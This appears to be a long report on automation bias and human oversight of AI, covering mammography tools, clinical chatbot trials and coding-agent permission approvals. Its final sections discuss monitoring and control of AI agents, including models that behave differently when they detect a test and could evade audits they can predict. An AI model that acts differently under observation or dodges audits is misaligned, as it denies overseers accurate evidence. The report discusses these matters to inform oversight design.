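In the Milan experiment, heatmaps roughly halved how often altered recommendations misled radiologists. Among the least experienced radiologists, heatmaps reduced the rate from 41.7% to 20.0% when they saw the AI's recommendation first. Even with heatmaps, about one in six altered recommendations misled the most experienced radiologists.

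The fall from 41.7% to 20.0% comes from only two radiologists and amounts to about 13 fewer errors in 60 cases. They saw the heatmaps only in the last round, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or growing suspicion of the AI. A more serious problem is that the researchers altered the recommendations but presumably not the heatmaps, so a mismatch between the two would have been a clue that something was wrong. When software makes a genuine mistake, its heatmap may reflect the same mistake and make it look more convincing.

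Heatmaps also do not reliably show where a tumour is. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of explanation methods, none of which tested how the explanations affected the people reading the mammograms. One study checked whether the strongest point on a heatmap fell inside a box a radiologist drew around the lesion. With Grad-CAM, the method used in the Milan experiment, it did so in 41% of cases, and with two related methods in 30% and 35%. The rates were almost the same when the software had correctly detected the cancer.

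A heatmap that points to the wrong place could still help if it makes the reader look again. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane recommends using heatmaps only to prompt a second look, never as reassurance, because they show which part of the image influenced the software's output but not why.

Written explanations seem more likely than heatmaps to persuade doctors of something false. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, tested explanations of chest X-ray findings on 85 healthcare practitioners. Text explanations made them rely on the AI too much, and adding heatmaps reduced the problem. A heatmap directs readers to part of the image, which they can check for themselves, whereas a fluent paragraph may make them think the finding has already been checked.

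The sources in Chanda's experiment had a similar effect. When the model was wrong and the doctors saw no support for its answer in the sources, they kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought a source supported the wrong answer, they kept their correct answer in only 8 of 23. Trusting a well-supported answer was reasonable, because the model was right on 92.9% of the questions where most doctors saw support, compared with 65.8% of the others. But the experiment did not assign the sources at random, and a doctor who was already inclined to switch may have judged the sources generously.

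The format of an AI's explanation can matter more than whether there is one. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4.

| What the radiologists saw | How often the model's main diagnosis was right | How often radiologists followed it when it was wrong |
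|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 25–31% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% |
| Five possible diagnoses with short justifications | 65% | 63–80% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, 12.2 percentage points above those without AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists catch the model's errors. The table gives little support for that, because they followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with almost no explanation. They followed correct diagnoses somewhat more often with the reasoning, and the model was also right more often in this format. The list of five diagnoses did the most harm, perhaps because it made radiologists less likely to consider others. Each format included only four to seven cases in which the main diagnosis was wrong, so the rates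 are uncertain.

Explanations can also fail without increasing trust. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. A biased AI with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, links over-reliance particularly to time pressure and to explanations that clinicians find very reassuring.

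None of this does much for cancers that a tool fails to mark, which usually come with no explanation to check.

### Lower thresholds

Manufacturers could lower the threshold so that fewer cancers go unmarked. Taib and colleagues recommend setting thresholds with assisted readers in mind, but they tested only one threshold, so they could not measure how readers respond when a tool marks more.

In an earlier study, Lunit's mammography tool found more cancers at a lower threshold but also gave more false positives. At the developer's suggested threshold, the tool had a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 89%, AuntMinnie reports. When the researchers lowered the threshold to match human readers, sensitivity rose to 91% and specificity fell to 77%. In one woman's mammogram, the tool marked a cancer at a threshold of 2.91 and missed it at 3.06.

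If the same rates applied to 10,000 women, 100 of whom have cancer, the lower threshold would mark seven more cancers and about 1,190 more healthy women. Readers who find 95% of marked cancers and 40% of unmarked ones, as in the earlier example, would find about four more cancers. The gain might be smaller if the extra marks took up readers' time or made them dismiss marks more readily. An experiment that gave the same readers output at two thresholds could measure this.

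### Keeping the skill to work alone

Bainbridge and the World Medical Association both recommend practice without automation, but researchers have not tested which schedule of work with and without AI best preserves skill. Colonoscopy offers only indirect evidence. Endoscopists in Poland and Japan all alternated between working with and without AI, and unaided detection fell only in Poland. Regular unaided work has therefore not been shown to preserve skill, though the decline in Poland may have had other causes.

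If an AI tool helps a clinic find more cancers, patients seen on days when staff work without it lose that benefit. Using the tool for a second read, after the radiologist has searched the whole image, may avoid this. The radiologist still practises searching, and the tool can still catch what they miss. But the practice is less useful if radiologists search less carefully because they expect help.

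Test sets let readers work alone without risk to patients. AuntMinnie reports that everyone who reads mammograms for the UK's national screening programme must take the PERFORMS tests, which give them individual feedback and a comparison with all other readers. This makes PERFORMS the most practical existing way to look for deskilling in breast screening. The programme could give the same test sets to readers who start using AI and readers who don't, and compare their results before and after the change.

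Such a comparison would reveal more about groups than about individuals. A test set contains about 35 cancers, so a reader whose sensitivity fell from 90% to 80% would miss three or four more. One reader's score could easily change that much by chance, but an average fall of ten points among 100 readers would be hard to attribute to chance. The comparison could still fail to detect reduced effort in the clinic, since readers know when they are taking a test.

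Sánchez proposes that hospitals that use AI should regularly test how well staff perform without it, but calls this a research question because nobody knows how often to test people or how small a loss in performance the tests could detect.

The evidence for training is weaker than its popularity suggests. In an essay, Pesapane recommends that trainees judge each image before opening the AI's output, record every disagreement and learn how a tool could fail in their own department. These habits are sensible, but the essay gives no evidence that teaching them prevents errors. When Skitka's students were told about the two kinds of error, only their commission errors fell significantly. A chatbot's mistakes also misled doctors with 20 hours of AI training, though the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison.

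### Checking the tool itself

Version checks on stored images, like those in Norway and with PERFORMS, can't reveal a problem caused by a new scanner. Hall reports that Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna, recommends regularly evaluating tools on a separate set of cases that represents each institution's patients. To cover both updates and new scanners, a hospital would need a set of old images to compare versions of the tool and a supply of recent images to check the scanners. Collecting enough recent cancer cases could take more than a year, as it would have in Aberdeen.

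Hospitals could also track how often doctors overrule a tool. Sánchez points out that a rate near zero may mean that doctors have stopped checking, that the tool is accurate, or that the cases are easy. A high rate may mean that doctors are alert or that they are tired of false alarms. The rate is more informative when someone also establishes whether the doctor or the tool was right, and doctors record why they accepted or rejected the output.

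### Removing the reader from normal X-rays

If doctors add little to a tool's work on easy cases, a hospital could let the tool report those cases on its own. Nobody would then mistake a hurried signature for an independent check, and radiologists would have more time for difficult cases. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) examines this option for the UK, where an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report.

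Nash and colleagues conclude that UK radiation regulations do not yet allow autonomous reporting. European regulators have certified one product, from Oxipit, to autonomously report chest X-rays that show no abnormality. The review also cites a survey in which 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

Doctors have not agreed on what counts as a normal chest X-ray. Some studies exclude X-rays with any old scar or harmless variation, while others count those with minor findings as normal. A patient with a normal X-ray may also need further tests. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan. A radiologist who reads the request form can recommend one, but software given only the X-ray lacks the information to do so.

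The time saved may also be less than it first appears. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which tools reached a sensitivity above 99%, but a specificity of only 28% to 67%. Suppose 400 of 1,000 chest X-rays are abnormal and the tool's sensitivity is 99%. At a specificity of 67%, it clears 402 normal X-rays and misses four abnormal ones, so radiologists have about 41% fewer to read and about one cleared X-ray in 100 is abnormal. At 28%, they have only 17% fewer to read, and about one cleared X-ray in 43 is abnormal. Many of the missed abnormalities may be minor.

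Radiology departments normally review radiologists' reports for discrepancies, but this no longer works for X-rays that no radiologist reads. Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the AI has cleared. Hospitals would still collect reports of harm, but staff report so few problems with medical devices that these reports are a poor substitute.

A random audit can also support a stop rule, which commits a hospital in advance to suspending a tool if the audit finds too many errors. The size of the audit largely determines whether the rule works. Suppose 1% of cleared X-rays are normally abnormal, and the rate then doubles to 2%. If the radiologists who re-read them find every miss, simple probability gives these results:

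| Cleared X-rays re-read | Expected misses, normally and after doubling | Suspend the tool at | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 and 4 | 5 misses | 5% | 37% |
| 500 | 5 and 10 | 10 misses | 3% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 10 and 20 | 16 misses | 5% | 84% |

A large hospital could probably manage 1,000 re-reads a year. Breast screening would need many more, because the tool in the earlier example missed a cancer in only one of every 892 women it left unmarked. Radiologists would have to re-read the mammograms of about 9,000 of those women to expect ten missed cancers among them, and they might miss some of the same cancers. Interval cancers would therefore remain an essential check, despite the delay.

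The same re-reads might help preserve skill. Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists who see only abnormal X-rays will become less confident about calling one normal, and that trainees will not learn how to make that call. They suggest mixing some normal X-rays into radiologists' lists, or having trainees give a second report on X-rays the AI has cleared. These extra X-rays can also serve as the audit if they look like ordinary work, because radiologists who know the AI has already cleared them may expect to find nothing and search less carefully.

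### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act classifies most AI medical devices as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate to the system, the people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the article calls automation bias.

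These duties do not yet apply to most medical devices. According to Sánchez, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed the start date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Article 14 covers three of the four conditions of control fairly directly: noticing errors, knowing the tool's limits and having the power to overrule it. It does not require anyone to check whether doctors can still decide well without the tool. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it does not require a test of unaided skill.

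Awareness of automation bias is also weak protection. Reminders to verify made no difference in Skitka's experiment, and Gu's participants still abandoned correct answers for wrong AI output despite an on-screen notice. Sánchez warns that someone can meet a human-in-the-loop requirement by countersigning a recommendation without examining it. Gitau wants software to make disagreement easy. Gitau also wants doctors to confirm AI recommendations explicitly before they enter the medical record, but a click on a confirmation button would not by itself show that the doctor had examined the recommendation.

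### Whether oversight rules can do harm

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to supervise algorithms as the policies require. Green argued that such policies can make matters worse, because requiring oversight can make a flawed algorithm seem safe enough to use. It also shifts blame from the agency that chose the algorithm, and the company that built it, to the person who was supposed to catch its mistakes. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works, with public review before they adopt it.

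Green's objection applies only partly to medical images. Radiologists can examine the same image as the tool, and a biopsy can often show whether they were right. In breast screening trials, radiologists dismissed many of the tools' false alarms, which suggests that their oversight was more than a formality. But the objection does apply to cancers that a tool doesn't mark, because a rule can require radiologists to look for these cancers without making success likely.

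One proposed safeguard is to keep a named person responsible, even if they can't catch every error. Thomas Dratsch, who led the experiment with simulated mammogram advice, told RSNA that making users feel accountable for their decisions can help reduce automation bias. The evidence for this in radiology is thin. In the nearest test, Agarwal's bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

Responsibility also gives a harmed patient someone to hold to account. Nash and colleagues note that no established framework determines who is liable when autonomous AI makes a mistake. Some people would hold the manufacturer responsible, and others the hospital. According to an opinion article that Sánchez cites, the body that handles negligence claims for the NHS in England has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor, so the question already arises even for tools that doctors supervise.

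Green's argument still allows for a named responsible person, but it affects who that should be. A radiologist can answer for how they read an image, but cannot tell from their own cases that a tool's misses have doubled. The person who chose the tool, sets its threshold and receives the audit results is much more likely to find out, and can protect patients if they also have the authority to switch the tool off.

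## What carries over to more capable AI systems

The tools that radiologists and pathologists use do one job each. A general system, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can attempt almost any task that someone describes in words. People increasingly use these systems as agents. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, a workshop report from CSET at Georgetown University, describes agents as systems that pursue complex goals in complex environments, make their own plans and act directly.

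Some differences between narrow tools and general systems may make general systems easier to oversee. So even if specialists defer to software that marks spots on an X-ray, it doesn't follow that people will oversee general systems even less well.

### Five differences

| Feature | Imaging tool | General system | Human control should become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | One question about one kind of image | Open-ended, often outside the user's own field | Harder |
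| Checking the output | Quick for a marked region, slow for an unmarked image | Often as much work as doing the task, but sometimes a quick test is enough | Usually harder |
| Learning the truth | Days for a biopsy, two years or more for interval cancers | Seconds for a program that crashes, perhaps never for some advice | Harder or easier, depending on the task |
| Stability | Fixed between updates, though new scanners can shift its scores | Changes with the wording of a request and with frequent new versions | Harder |
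| Acting and arguing | Displays marks and scores | Can carry out actions and produce arguments for its answers | Harder, though it can also pause for a decision |

Omissions are harder to catch in a treatment plan than in a mammogram, because a radiologist can search the whole image but no one can search for everything a plan might have left out. A plan that leaves out a vital test can look complete, much as an unmarked mammogram can look healthy. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on 100 cases based on doctors' requests for specialist advice, with specialists rating about 42 possible actions per case. Depending on the system, following its recommendations directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Even the worst system was safer than doing nothing, which could have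 caused severe harm in 37% of cases.

People also use general systems in fields they know less well. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians wrote treatment plans and could revise them after seeing AI recommendations. They left 22.1% of their plans unchanged in familiar cases but only 7.5% in specialist ones. Revising was sensible, because their adherence to recommended practice in the specialist cases rose from 30.2% to 60.4%, but it meant they relied on the AI most where they were least able to notice its mistakes.

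Sánchez hypothesizes that AI has helped doctors more with images than with open-ended diagnosis because its output on images is easier to check. Checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, while checking a mark on an image does not. This fits research cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, in which people deferred more as output became harder to verify. Some output from more general AI systems is easier to check than a mammogram reading. For example, a programmer can run new code against a set of tests in seconds, although the tests catch only the failures that someone thought of.

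Researchers may have to do a lot of work to learn whether medical advice was right. For *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a study in two Nigerian clinics, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had physicians examine patients themselves to evaluate health workers' AI-assisted plans for them, and also used laboratory tests. Without such checks, poor performance can go unnoticed for a long time. Sánchez describes a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. It missed two-thirds of the cases, which was hard for clinicians to notice because they saw its alerts one patient at a time.

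General systems are also less stable. When Wu and colleagues changed details of their cases that should not have affected the advice, every model did worse. Bengio and colleagues call the abilities of general systems "jagged", because a system can excel at difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. A radiologist can learn over months which cancers a tool tends to miss, but nobody can learn a general system's weaknesses across thousands of tasks before the next version arrives. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that developers find it harder to test models reliably before release, because models more often distinguish a test from real use. The most capable models are also becoming harder to monitor.

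Unlike Google Maps in Karnofsky's example, an agent can take the next step itself unless its designers make it wait. A general system can also support a wrong answer with apparent evidence. In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, doctors gave up correct answers far more often when they thought a cited source supported the model's wrong answer.

### Doctors who consult chatbots

In a trial that Ethan Goh and colleagues published in 2024, 50 physicians diagnosed complex written cases using conventional reference sources, and some of them, chosen at random, could also use GPT-4. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The interval for the physicians' gain ran from -4 to +8 points, which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

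Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but did not test either explanation. If the physicians did dismiss good advice, they resembled the radiologists in Agarwal's experiment, who gave AI too little weight.

A 2025 trial in Pakistan found the opposite weakness. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had six written cases to diagnose and could consult ChatGPT's advice. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases.

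| Average result across all six cases | Advice without errors | Advice with errors in three cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received good advice. If the errors lowered accuracy only in the other three, physicians given wrong advice diagnosed about 62% of those cases correctly, compared with about 90% for physicians given good advice.

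The trial had no untrained comparison group, so it can't show whether the training helped. It also had no group working without the chatbot, so the gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the lost benefit of correct advice, as in Dratsch's mammogram experiment.

A Spanish simulation, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), separated the two more clearly by running the AI in every consultation but hiding its suggestions in some. Thirteen family doctors conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. Most of the agreement would have occurred anyway, because the doctors and the AI tended to make the same mistakes. The remaining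 17 points could be due to chance. Overall, showing the suggestions raised the share of consultations in which the doctor's top three diagnoses included the correct one from 62.3% to 74.6%. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

These trials used models that are now old. For an updated version of their paper, Wu and colleagues ran a trial in April 2026 with GPT-5.4, then the strongest model in their tests when given the same kind of instructions as the physicians. They asked 101 American physicians to write plans for six cases each. The physicians could use the model for two cases, any resource for another two, and any resource except AI for the remaining two.

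Physicians wrote better plans when they had access to AI, but still scored below leading models used without a physician. They left out many appropriate recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them, and they averaged only 1.8 messages per case when they used it. If they had added all its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the plans they submitted and the model's advice.

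The scoring probably favours the models, so physicians shouldn't necessarily copy them in everything. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge physicians may not see as their job. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* warns that models can score well on this kind of evaluation by producing complete checklists, because it penalises omissions more than unnecessary tests or referrals.

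Better models may therefore not solve the problem found in Goh's trial, because physicians still have to recognise which advice to take. In Chanda's experiment, doctors adopted the model's answer in 64% of the cases where only the model had been right, and in 35% of those where only the doctor had been right. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but doing so perfectly would have meant rates of 100% and 0%.

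AI advice seems able to help people whether they see it before or after forming their own opinion. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a recent randomised trial in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses in both arrangements, but neither clearly beat the AI alone.

### An AI check in Kenyan clinics

The largest of these trials tested a general model in a more limited role. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without the model. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and often treat patients without a senior colleague to consult. According to Michigan Public (2026), GPT-4o checks an officer's patient notes in the background as the officer types them. One officer said the tool kept a child from being sent home with a condition that a specialist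 later confirmed.

Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the software had issued a red alert, which flags something in the notes as wrong or harmful. They considered 91.8% of its advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

The experts thought the officers' response was unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Only 82 pieces of advice were rated neutral or worse, so at least 634 of the unjustified responses were to advice that was mostly or entirely sound. In most of these cases, the officer presumably did not fully follow the advice. These officers did not defer automatically, but they were poor judges of when to ignore the software.

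In a Kenyan study summarised in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), the AI gave harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters. Clinicians followed them at least partly in 59% of those encounters, or about one in 22 overall. Follow-up found no resulting harm to patients.

In the randomised trial, experts more often judged treatment plans appropriate when officers had the AI. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Someone who judged the tool only by the officers' notes would be more confident in it than the patients' results justify.

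An earlier study of the same tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. The researchers reported that these results required fitting the tool to the clinics' workflow and actively encouraging staff to use it. This supports the view that careful design can improve care, even if it does not make each clinician a reliable judge of the AI's advice.

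### Approving a coding agent's actions

Programmers use agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code to edit files and run commands on their computers. In its basic mode, Claude Code asks for permission before many of these actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests.

We can't tell from that figure alone whether users are deferring or their trust is justified. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who read every command and rejected only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%, while a user who approved everything without reading would approve 100%. Radiologists' agreement with a tool is hard to interpret for the same reason.

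Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work, so they are not passive in general. Plans come up less often than commands, and users can judge a plan by whether it describes what they want. But they may reject many plans because they prefer another approach, so the rejection rate is weak evidence of whether they would notice a dangerous plan.

Anthropic tested this more directly with 1,053 paid testers. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. They also ran the commands past an automated check, a program that blocks risky actions. The testers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the check blocked 89%. The published counts show how the two overlapped:

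| Dangerous commands | Blocked by the automated check | Allowed by the automated check |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected by the tester | 137 | 6 |
| Approved by the tester | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught about 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. The check alone stopped 89.0% of the commands, and requiring a tester's approval for every command as well would have raised that only to 89.6%. As with mammograms, a second reviewer adds little if they miss the same cases as the first.

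The testers also became less careful over a session, rejecting about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, as theories of vigilance predict. Gomes and McPeak, writing for the company behind the coding agent Cursor, likewise report that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts.

This is strong evidence that approving each command can become a formality. But the testers worked in an environment set up for the study, and they might have been more careful with their own files, where they had more to lose. Anthropic was also arguing for a product change, and it does not report how many harmless commands the check blocked in this experiment. The check's 89% is hard to evaluate without that number, because each false alarm interrupts the agent's work.

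Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. A model graded the harm, and because users chose their own mode, differences in users or tasks could explain the gap.

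Experienced users give Claude Code more freedom. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study of millions of interactions. New users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong.

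The rise in interruptions is some evidence against simple complacency, since people who had stopped watching would presumably interrupt less. But users also have more occasion to interrupt agents that run without approval. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. To find out whether experienced users catch more errors, researchers would need to plant errors in their sessions, as Anthropic did with its testers.

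Oversight was also less common for harder work. Among businesses and developers using Anthropic's models through its programming interface, 87% of the agent's actions in simple tasks involved some human oversight, compared with 67% in complex ones. This may be partly because approving every step of a long task takes time, but people were still less involved in work that is probably harder to check afterwards.

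In August 2026, Anthropic began making the automated check the default for many Claude Code users. The agent now carries out actions that the check classifies as safe, usually without a decision from the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. People may catch more dangerous commands when they are asked to review fewer actions, but the testers missed about five out of six even early in a session, so fewer requests alone would probably not be enough.

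### AI that checks AI

The automated check may be one way to oversee systems that people can't keep up with. Wu and colleagues tried something similar with medical advice by having models review their own answers or those of other models. Review by a different model beat self-review by an average of 2.6 points, probably because different models make partly different mistakes. The choice of final reviewer mattered more than the mix of models, and some combinations did worse than the best model alone.

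A model that checks another model may miss many of the same errors if both were trained on similar material, so the people in charge need to know how well the checking model works. They can test it by planting known errors and by auditing a random sample of the actions it allowed, which is more manageable than approving every action. But they must be able to recognise the errors in that sample. A model's success at catching crude dangerous commands is also little evidence that it would catch subtle ones.

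If an AI check removes 89% of dangerous actions, the ones left for people to catch also become about nine times rarer. This is good for safety but gives people even less reason to keep looking. Their time may then be best spent setting the rules for the check and investigating what it blocks, which is closer to managing a screening programme than to reading each case as a radiologist does.

### How far imaging can guide predictions

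The argument for pessimism is that people miss a tool's omissions even in imaging, where conditions for catching them are favourable. The Nottingham readers had years of training, saw the same image as the tool and had one question to answer, yet they missed many more cancers when the tool left them unmarked. Someone reviewing a large program or a treatment plan in an unfamiliar field has fewer of these advantages, and will probably struggle more to catch omissions in such open-ended work.

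This argument depends on people trusting general systems at least as much as imaging tools, but the trials by Goh, Wu and Agweyu suggest that medical staff often use general systems too little. People may stay wary of a chatbot that sometimes makes obvious mistakes, which would protect them from some of its errors. That wariness could fade as the obvious mistakes become rarer. Losing skill is also a concern. Engineers who used an AI assistant learned less from a coding task, but a short experiment with learners is weak evidence of what experienced people will be able to do after years of delegation.

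Imaging also offers grounds for optimism. Breast screening programmes that use AI have found more cancers without a clear rise in interval cancers, even though individual readers can defer to the AI. They did this partly by deciding in advance which cases needed more human attention. Companies could do the same with agents, for example by reserving human review for irreversible actions. But researchers in Sweden could design their programme around AI scores they had already tested on women whose outcomes they knew, and few open-ended tasks have a comparable record.

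If a general system can distinguish a test from real use, its results on stored cases or planted errors may not represent its ordinary work. Imaging doesn't really have this problem, because a mammography tool's errors depend on the image, not on whether anyone is checking. Auditing a random sample of finished real work avoids the problem, provided that the records are complete and the system can't predict which work people will audit. Legal duties to let people oversee or stop a system do not by themselves ensure that such audits happen.

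Policymakers therefore have to decide how much to infer from simpler tools before they have direct evidence about more capable ones. Bengio and colleagues call the wider problem the "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to harm. Evidence about imaging software has often arrived slowly. Lehman's large study of the old mammography software appeared 17 years after American regulators first approved such software. OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-5.6, within about three months of Wu's trial of GPT-5.4.
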